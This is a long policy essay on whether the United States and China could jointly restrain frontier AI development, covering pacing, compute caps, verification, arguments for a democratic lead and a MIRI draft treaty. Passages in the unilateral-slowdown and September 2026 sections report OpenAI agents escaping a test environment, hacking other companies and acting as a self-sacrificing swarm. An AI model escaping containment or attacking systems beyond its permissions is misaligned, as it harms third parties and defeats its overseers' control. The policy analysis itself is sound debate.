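# Joint Restraint Between the United States and China as an Alternative to AI Dominance

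## Joint restraint and the two outcomes it is set against

Debate in Washington over artificial intelligence (AI) and China is usually limited to two outcomes. Either the United States and its allies lead in the most capable AI systems, or an authoritarian state does, which in practice means China. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted a "democratic AI" with an "authoritarian AI" and wrote, as Fortune (2024) reported, that "there is no third option". He has since made the same argument to Congress, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*.

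OpenAI's rival Anthropic also presents two scenarios in a policy paper about 2028. It urges Washington to tighten controls on the advanced chips that reach Chinese laboratories, and suggests that the United States and its allies might then lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other scenario, authoritarian regimes set the rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Both companies argue for a democratic lead, the strategy of keeping the United States and its allies ahead of authoritarian states in advanced AI.

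This choice leaves out joint restraint, an arrangement in which the United States and China both limit the pace, scale or kind of their AI development, each on condition that the other does. Because of that condition, neither government would have to hold back its own companies while the other's carried on, and either could resume if the other cheated. Wanting a lead does not strictly rule out joint restraint. Anthropic, for example, supports talking to Chinese experts about AI safety in its paper, and says that a large lead would help those talks.

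### What counts as restraint

Writers on the subject use "slowdown", "pause" and "pacing" almost interchangeably, but their proposals differ in who would slow down and what they would stop doing.

A unilateral slowdown involves one country or company acting alone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes two versions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means using its margin for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. A single developer can do either immediately, without anyone else's consent. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, after its own AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios'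 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But if the United States had the lead that Anthropic hopes for and China kept going at full speed, American developers could stop for only one to two years before China caught up.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes a fairly concrete version for automated AI R&D, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. Policymakers would first specify the thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. Fist, Khan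 and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they recommend preparing for it.

A compute cap is narrower and easier to specify. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a cap limits how much a developer may use to train one model. Under the cap, developers can move as fast as they like and look for algorithms that get more capability from the same compute.

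A conditional halt stops one class of development entirely until conditions set in advance are met. A pause of six months or a year ends on a fixed date, whether or not any problems have been solved.

A country could adopt pacing, a cap or a halt on its own. These measures become joint restraint only when both governments accept them and each makes its compliance depend on the other's.

Risk communication differs from joint restraint because it doesn't limit AI development. Two governments can warn each other about accidents or compare how they test models while both keep building. One example is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Berkowitz (2026) reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Another is the direct channel for communicating about serious AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up that month. According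 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment covers how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit what developers in either country can train.

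### Models, chips and what an inspector could see

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in two broad stages. During pre-training, the network predicts the next fragment of text (a token) over trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good scores. The developer can then run the trained model, a process called inference, in which the model takes in a question or task and computes a response token by token.

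One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take, purely for illustration, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take some 475 years over that. Ten thousand of them, working together, would take about 17 days. Inference costs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the cluster that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it at once. For automated AI R&D those copies matter as much as the training run did, and a cap on training compute does not touch them.

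AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. They are also the easiest input to observe. People can carry data and algorithms across a border on a memory stick, or ideas in their heads. Chips, by contrast, come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Developers then have to install them by the thousand in buildings that draw a lot of power. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that auditors compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that each side declares, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared chips. Carlsmith also regards the supply chain as a significant source of leverage. Finding a chip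 does not reveal what it is being used for, however. The same hardware can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the two look much alike from outside the building.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Breakout is leaving or secretly breaking an agreement to gain a capability before the other side can respond. Inspectors have to catch cheating early enough for the other side to react, but they don't have to make it impossible. In the example above, a hidden cluster of ten thousand chips finishes its run in 17 days, so inspectors who visit twice a year could miss it entirely. A run a hundred times larger on the same chips would take nearly five years. How much inspectors must detect, and how quickly, therefore depends heavily on how many chips a cheat could hide.

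### From a six-month pause to "Pacing the Frontier"

The idea of slowing AI became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Within about a week, a former Google employee backed slowing down in an article for The Conversation but saw no sign that the industry would do so. No leading company announced such a pause.

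The Future of Life Institute went much further in its next major statement, on October 22, 2025, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, but it gives no test for either one and does not mention any government that would enforce the ban.

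A letter published on July 28, 2026, brought the subject into the AI companies themselves. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of those companies wrote that the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

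The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Deseret News (2026) described the request as slowing development until humans can be sure of controlling the models, and Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace.

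The signatories include some of the most senior people in the industry:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google
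- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI

The list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it on the first day. By August 12 it had 1,376. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays an early tally of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of each company's staff by LinkedIn's count. The signers are a small minority of employees but include a much larger share of the well-known ones.

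Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google had not replied when Gold's story ran. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. This departs from the "no third option" position, although OpenAI's statement describes work led by the US government and doesn't mention a bargain with China. New Jersey congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In September, a text on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) went further in one respect, calling on the laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing framework among themselves that third parties could check. An agreement among these companies would not bind the Chinese government.

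The people who signed disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good and signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Dean Ball of OpenAI came closest to joint restraint when he said, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that a mechanism need not be global at first because the United States and China would probably be enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the wording plays down the danger and that "security measures" would be useless against a machine that improves itself.

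### The charges against it

Opponents of a deal between Washington and Beijing make three main charges, and people who favor slowing down share some of them.

Critics of joint restraint first object that nobody could verify it, an argument the AI Frontiers commentary describes and then disputes. Neither country would accept monitoring that exposed trade secrets and other sensitive information, and the tools that might check a chip's work without exposing it are not yet robust. A government set on cheating could extract secret keys from the hardware and fake the record of what its chips had computed. On this view, an agreement has to wait for years of research. The commentary instead proposes putting human inspectors inside each other's companies, with access to the records, though it is unclear whether either government would let them in.

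They also say it would be unstable, because each side would gain from racing ahead while the other held back. Each would know this about the other, so even a well-monitored agreement might collapse at the first suspicion of breakout. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks that description may be too bleak. If racing carries a high enough risk of catastrophe for the racer too, a country can be better off holding back as long as its rival does. The difficulty is then to make each side confident that the other will hold back.

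The last objection is that joint restraint misjudges Beijing. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a blunt form of it among common objections, that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". A more careful version is that the Chinese government might sign an agreement in order to catch up, or might not believe in the danger at all. Carlsmith wants the world to have the option of restraint, but one of his main worries about using it is unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian regimes. He also points out that a government that thinks the risks are imaginary may race whatever its rival does, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

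## Why advocates of a democratic lead reject joint restraint

Some of the best-known advocates of a democratic lead would like AI to develop more slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for exactly that. They reject joint restraint, or all but narrow forms of it, because they think the United States can't safely slow down for long by itself and that nobody could hold Beijing to a broad deal. Advocates rarely set the argument out in full, but its steps are roughly these:

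1. If the United States stops alone, China will take the lead.
2. The two countries can stop together only if each can verify that the other has stopped.
3. Verification is not good enough to catch a cheat in time.
4. A country that cheated successfully could gain a decisive advantage.
5. Therefore democracies should keep developing AI and stay ahead.

Much of this argument is empirical. Whether China would take the lead depends on how far behind it is and how fast its laboratories could progress without American models to learn from. Whether inspectors could detect cheating depends on their tools and access, both of which can improve. The claim about a decisive advantage is a forecast about systems that nobody has built. The need for verification is more a judgment about trust, and weak checks can be acceptable if a country would gain very little by breaking the agreement.

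The more a country could gain by cheating, the better verification has to be. Occasional inspections would be enough if a year of secret work produced only a slightly better chatbot, but inspectors would have to find the work within weeks or months if it produced a weapon the other side couldn't counter.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of continuing development. Someone who expects fast development to end with humans losing control of AI could accept every listed premise and still want the United States to stop.

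### Aschenbrenner on why a deal would break down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and to make perhaps a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At that speed, a country a few months behind could face weapons several generations ahead of its own.

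Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", and not only because he distrusted China. He argued that a government that feared AI enough to negotiate would also see what AI could do for its economy and armed forces, so both sides would be tempted to cheat. He expected any arms control arrangement in a close race to be "extremely unstable".

Aschenbrenner explained the instability by comparing two kinds of nuclear disarmament. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals late in the Cold War, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would not have let either one defeat the other. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build a handful in secret could threaten everyone else. He thought that a halt to advanced AI would resemble the world with no weapons, because a short crash program could put a country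 that cheated far ahead.

This is a strong argument against a complete halt if a lead of a few months is decisive. It is weaker against a limit that leaves both countries with powerful AI and some ability to defend themselves, since that looks more like the arsenals of the late Cold War. Aschenbrenner did want to offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that the United States would win.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

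Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the case in much more detail and presents two scenarios. In the scenario Anthropic prefers, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world. The two countries don't agree to limit AI development in either scenario.

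Part of the argument is that powerful AI could make repression easier. A government that wants to monitor and punish its population has always needed many people to do the work, and some of them may refuse. AI could replace this workforce. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale.

Anthropic also argues that new AI capabilities can reach an army within weeks. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software weaknesses and chain them into an attack on its own. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. The example is a good reason to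 care about who is ahead, but it is much weaker evidence that a few months' lead would be decisive, because the United States had such a model first and did not gain anything close to military dominance over China.

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. This expectation is in some tension with Aschenbrenner's case against treaties, which depends on there being something close to a finish line. If the contest never ends, a country that discovers cheating may still have time to catch up.

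Advocates also argue that close competition makes AI less safe. With a rival just behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic doubts that Chinese developers would make up for this with safety work of their own. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

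### Would China take the lead?

Anthropic's own evidence on chips complicates the claim that China would pull ahead if American developers stopped. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close partly by smuggling American chips or renting them abroad, and partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

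Distillation can help a developer catch up with an existing model, but it is a poor way to get far beyond it. If American developers paused, Chinese laboratories would have no newer American models to copy and would have to advance the frontier with much less hardware. The essay *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could set the pace of AI alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covered the employees' letter, thinks Amodei understates the American lead and especially doubts that China would advance the frontier far.

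Kumari (2026), however, writes in *AI slow down* that Chinese companies have learned to get more out of limited hardware. She cites figures from Larridin, an AI measurement platform, as reported by Fortune. In those figures, several Chinese models handled about 75 percent of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks.

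The length of the pause matters more than any of these figures. American developers could probably stop for a few months without losing the lead, but if they stopped indefinitely, even a slow competitor would eventually pass them. The premise is therefore a much stronger argument against an open-ended unilateral halt than against a short one.

### Amodei's position, 2024 to early 2026

Amodei set out what he called an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually find it better to take the benefits and stop competing. Any restraint in this plan is one-sided, because only China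 would stop competing.

He repeated this priority after the Paris AI summit in 2025. In a statement that Anthropic published, he wrote that "we must ensure democratic societies lead in AI" and that authoritarian countries must not use it to gain global military dominance.

Amodei wrote at length about the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), but he also criticized earlier calls for extreme action that lacked the evidence to justify it. He thought any attempt to stop AI would fail, because other companies would continue if one held back, and authoritarian states would continue if all the democracies held back. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took this as a commitment to racing. Amodei did leave room for a modest slowdown, in which democracies could build a lead of a few years by denying chips to autocracies and use some of it to work more carefully.

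In a New York Times interview the following month, he was reportedly open to a slowdown that both countries adopted and could verify. That would make verification his main condition, but his next policy essay focused on the coalition of democracies.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei imagined a data center containing the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, another 10 million to making drones, and so on. He wrote that a country even three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met its standards.

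The comparison with swordsmen concerns a gap of three years, so it doesn't show that a country that gained three months by cheating would have the same advantage. To show that, Amodei would also need Aschenbrenner's claim that automated research can turn a small head start into a very large one before anyone reacts.

### What changed in September 2026

By September, Amodei had decided that the leading companies should slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that attacked other companies in July had sacrificed themselves for the group, as if devoted to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

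He still thought that the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. By the time he wrote, they had plenty to study in current models. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" and they used it well, he wrote, the risk of something going seriously wrong could fall greatly.

Amodei thinks China limits how much of that time the democracies can take. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his essay as saying that AI development in democracies can slow only by the amount of the American lead. Anthropic's May paper put that lead at "at least several months", with considerable uncertainty. If it is close to several months, American companies can't gain an extra year or two on their own. They would need a much larger lead, which is why Amodei wants tighter export controls,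 or they would need China to slow down too.

Amodei has acknowledged in writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. He told CBS that the possibility that China would not slow down was his "toughest dilemma", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. He also told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark that Shultz (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

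The September essay also sets a test for agreements. Kumari reports that Amodei would want either strong verification or limits modest enough that a violation would not create an existential military advantage. He then goes through possible agreements in order of difficulty, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes as four levels. Press accounts of the essay give their content roughly as follows:

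- A ban on certain dangerous uses, such as AI assistance with biological weapons.
- Tests of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks, perhaps with a global standards body.
- A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.
- A broad limit on the overall rate of AI development, or a full pause.

The Anthropic co-founder supports starting with narrow agreements. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits later. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify, and Kumari adds that he sees a potentially enormous incentive to break any broad limit.

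This was a real concession, because a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors would be joint restraint on the kind of development Amodei fears most. The New Indian Express commentary objects that he has no way to measure it. Satellites can count missiles but can't show what the chips in a data center are doing. If the objection holds, the speed limit fails Amodei's test for the same reason a full pause does.

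Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again distinguished pacing from pausing. He proposed that Congress set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in the United States. He also asked Washington to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the new incident channel. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

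Amodei supports that judgment by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely. Only the first reason has anything to do with cheating. Perfect verification would remove much of that worry, but the other two reasons would still count against a pause. Mowshowitz has therefore asked him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. An advocate who would say no objects to the pause itself, so better inspection would not change his mind.

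### Critics of the two-way choice

Critics reply that the argument makes an American lead look safer than it is by comparing it only with a Chinese one. Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, made this case in *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month as *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that researchers are closer to building AI that outthinks humans than to knowing how to control it. He wrote that both sides lose this race if either gets to the end, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

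If Tegmark is right, there is much less reason to worry about cheating. A country that secretly built uncontrollable AI would harm itself as well as its rival, so each government would have a selfish reason to restrain its own companies. He proposed that the United States and China each adopt binding safety standards at home and then press other countries to follow. Both could still develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes.

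Amodei would answer that careful developers can build powerful AI safely. If so, the winner does gain something, and the incentive to cheat returns. Carlsmith's point that a government that doubts the danger may race anyway also counts against Tegmark's argument.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper, that American companies and commentators had claimed with little evidence that China was racing for such a system. He argued that Chinese policy seemed more focused on using AI across the economy. Talk of a race can help create one, because each government sees the other's preparations as a threat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a similar pattern in the United States, where a general concern about AI misuse in 2021 and 2022 became a concern about China in particular and led to the first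 sweeping export controls in October 2022.

Anthropic replies that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors and is determined to lead. The spending shows that China wants to be strong in AI, but not whether its leaders are trying to build superintelligence or, as Ó hÉigeartaigh believes, mainly want useful products and industrial strength.

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts more of Amodei's case than most critics do. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that one country might have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or military drones. To dominate an opponent, a country would need a specific advantage, such as cyberattacks that the other side could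 neither detect nor repair, and would have to keep it long enough to use it.

He also notices that Amodei describes AI differently depending on the subject. In Amodei's writing on safety, future systems may escape human control, but in his writing on China, the same systems carry out the orders of the government that owns them. A person can fear both outcomes, and Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks too. But the more likely a loss of control is, the less either country gains by being first.

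Bauschard sees dangers in an American lead too. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A fair comparison would therefore include the risk that pursuing a lead helps cause a war.

### Whether the third option is available

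Advocates reply that critics are comparing an imperfect American strategy with an ideal treaty. A government can choose only among policies it can carry out, and a perfectly verified pause is not an option for a president who has no way to verify it. If the only available form of joint restraint is one that China could secretly break, advocates argue, critics should compare the American strategy with that form, which would probably give China the lead.

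An advocate of a democratic lead could also think that joint restraint had a good chance of working and still reject it because failure would do so much harm. If Washington tries to build a two-year lead and gets only one year, it still has a lead, but if China secretly breaks an agreement, Washington may not find out until China has moved ahead.

But a large lead may not be achievable either. The lead Anthropic hopes for depends on Washington closing gaps in its chip controls and stopping distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the Trump administration has been open to selling China some advanced chips and has avoided tougher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia. Beijing could retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need. Critics can reasonably assume some progress on verification if advocates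 can assume that governments will overcome these problems.

Some of the difficulty may also come from a lack of effort. An essay on the AI Impacts blog asks what prevents the heads of the leading laboratories from agreeing on a mutual pause, working out how to police it and taking the idea to China's leader. This is a fair challenge to people who call an agreement impossible before anyone has tried to negotiate one, though it makes diplomacy sound easier than it is, since company executives can't commit the United States to a treaty or inspect a Chinese military site. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests drawing on decades of arms control to design checks that work between rivals with little trust in each other.

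Amodei's own list of possible agreements shows that joint restraint is too varied to call infeasible as a whole. A ban on AI help with biological weapons could pass his test even with imperfect checks, but it would do little to slow AI. A broad limit would provide the time he wants, but it would also give each side its strongest reason to cheat. The speed limit on self-improvement falls between these, and whether it is feasible depends on exactly what the two countries would agree to limit.

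## What an agreement would limit

A month after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that could impose one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the agreement article by article, with their best guesses for the numbers. In a 2026 version, Scher and colleagues present it as an example of what the Future of Life Institute's ban could look like in practice.

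Other designs would restrict much less. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would require developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would have governments set risk thresholds and step in only if developers crossed them.

### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. They would be the first two members of its executive council, which could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the agreement day to day.

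Scher and colleagues don't think two countries would be enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

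The rules for a new training run depend on how much compute it uses:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and open the code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

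The limit for post-training is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and it also covers further training of any model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't take those models back, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the compute used to train current models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* puts frontier models such as Claude and Gemini at roughly 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

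To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, they would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can make a model more capable without using more compute. The restrictions cover improved ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments should monitor and which they should ban. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the work. This could lead to a constitutional challenge in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats some nuclear information as secret from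 the moment anyone produces it, even outside government, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates free speech.

Much AI work would stay legal under an agreement. People could keep using existing models, and researchers could build AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery. The technical body could also allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

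The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues don't set exact conditions for ending it, but they suggest several, including a record of alignment researchers solving problems over many years and strong controls on misuse. Both governments would have to approve any lasting change to the thresholds, so either could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied.

### The costs its authors admit

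Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. Both countries would train under the same limit, so American companies couldn't use their extra chips to train a better model. They could keep running the stronger models they already had, but could improve them only a little. For anyone who wants democracies to lead in AI, losing the American lead is probably the draft's greatest drawback.

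Inspections could also leak sensitive information. Each country's inspectors would check the code for mid-sized training runs in the other country. They wouldn't be allowed to take data off site, and the technical body would have to protect trade secrets. But it would also have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. An American company that had found a better training method could therefore reveal it to the Chinese government by applying for permission to use it.

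Under an agreement, the world would miss out on the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race is more likely than an agreement to end in authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might have no rival.

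Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Amodei, who believes careful developers can build powerful AI safely, has much less reason to accept the same drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and they propose starting with transparency measures and building toward the full agreement.

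### From FLOP to chips and days

The time a training run takes is its compute divided by the combined speed of the chips:

time = C ÷ (n × s)

where C is the compute in FLOP, n the number of chips and s the useful FLOP per second from each chip. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴. A cluster of 1,000 then performs 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 7 hours. The table gives the times for the draft's three thresholds.

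| Chips | 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 10²⁴ FLOP (training limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The 16-chip cutoff fits the main training limit fairly well. Someone who stayed just within the cutoff would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work. By then the model would probably be out of date.

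The cutoff works less well for the post-training limit. At the speed in the table, 16 chips would take six months to reach 10²³ FLOP, or only 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumption. Someone could therefore download a powerful model and train it past the legal limit without owning enough chips to have to register.

The governments would know where a large data center was, but an operator with 100,000 chips could complete an illegal run there in less than a day. A register alone wouldn't catch that, so the draft also requires continuous on-site monitoring. A higher cap would give inspectors more time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the same chips for more than nine months, but a cap at that level would allow models about as large as today's best.

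### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap gets weaker as researchers find ways to train the same model with less compute. Suppose their methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP can produce what once required

C × gᵗ

which researchers call effective compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, effective compute under a fixed cap is 27 times higher after three years. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be worth 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start of the agreement. A little over six years in, it could match a run of 10²⁷.

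These projections are very sensitive to the rate. The multiple after three years would be 8 if efficiency doubled each year and 125 if it rose fivefold each year. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about 7, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

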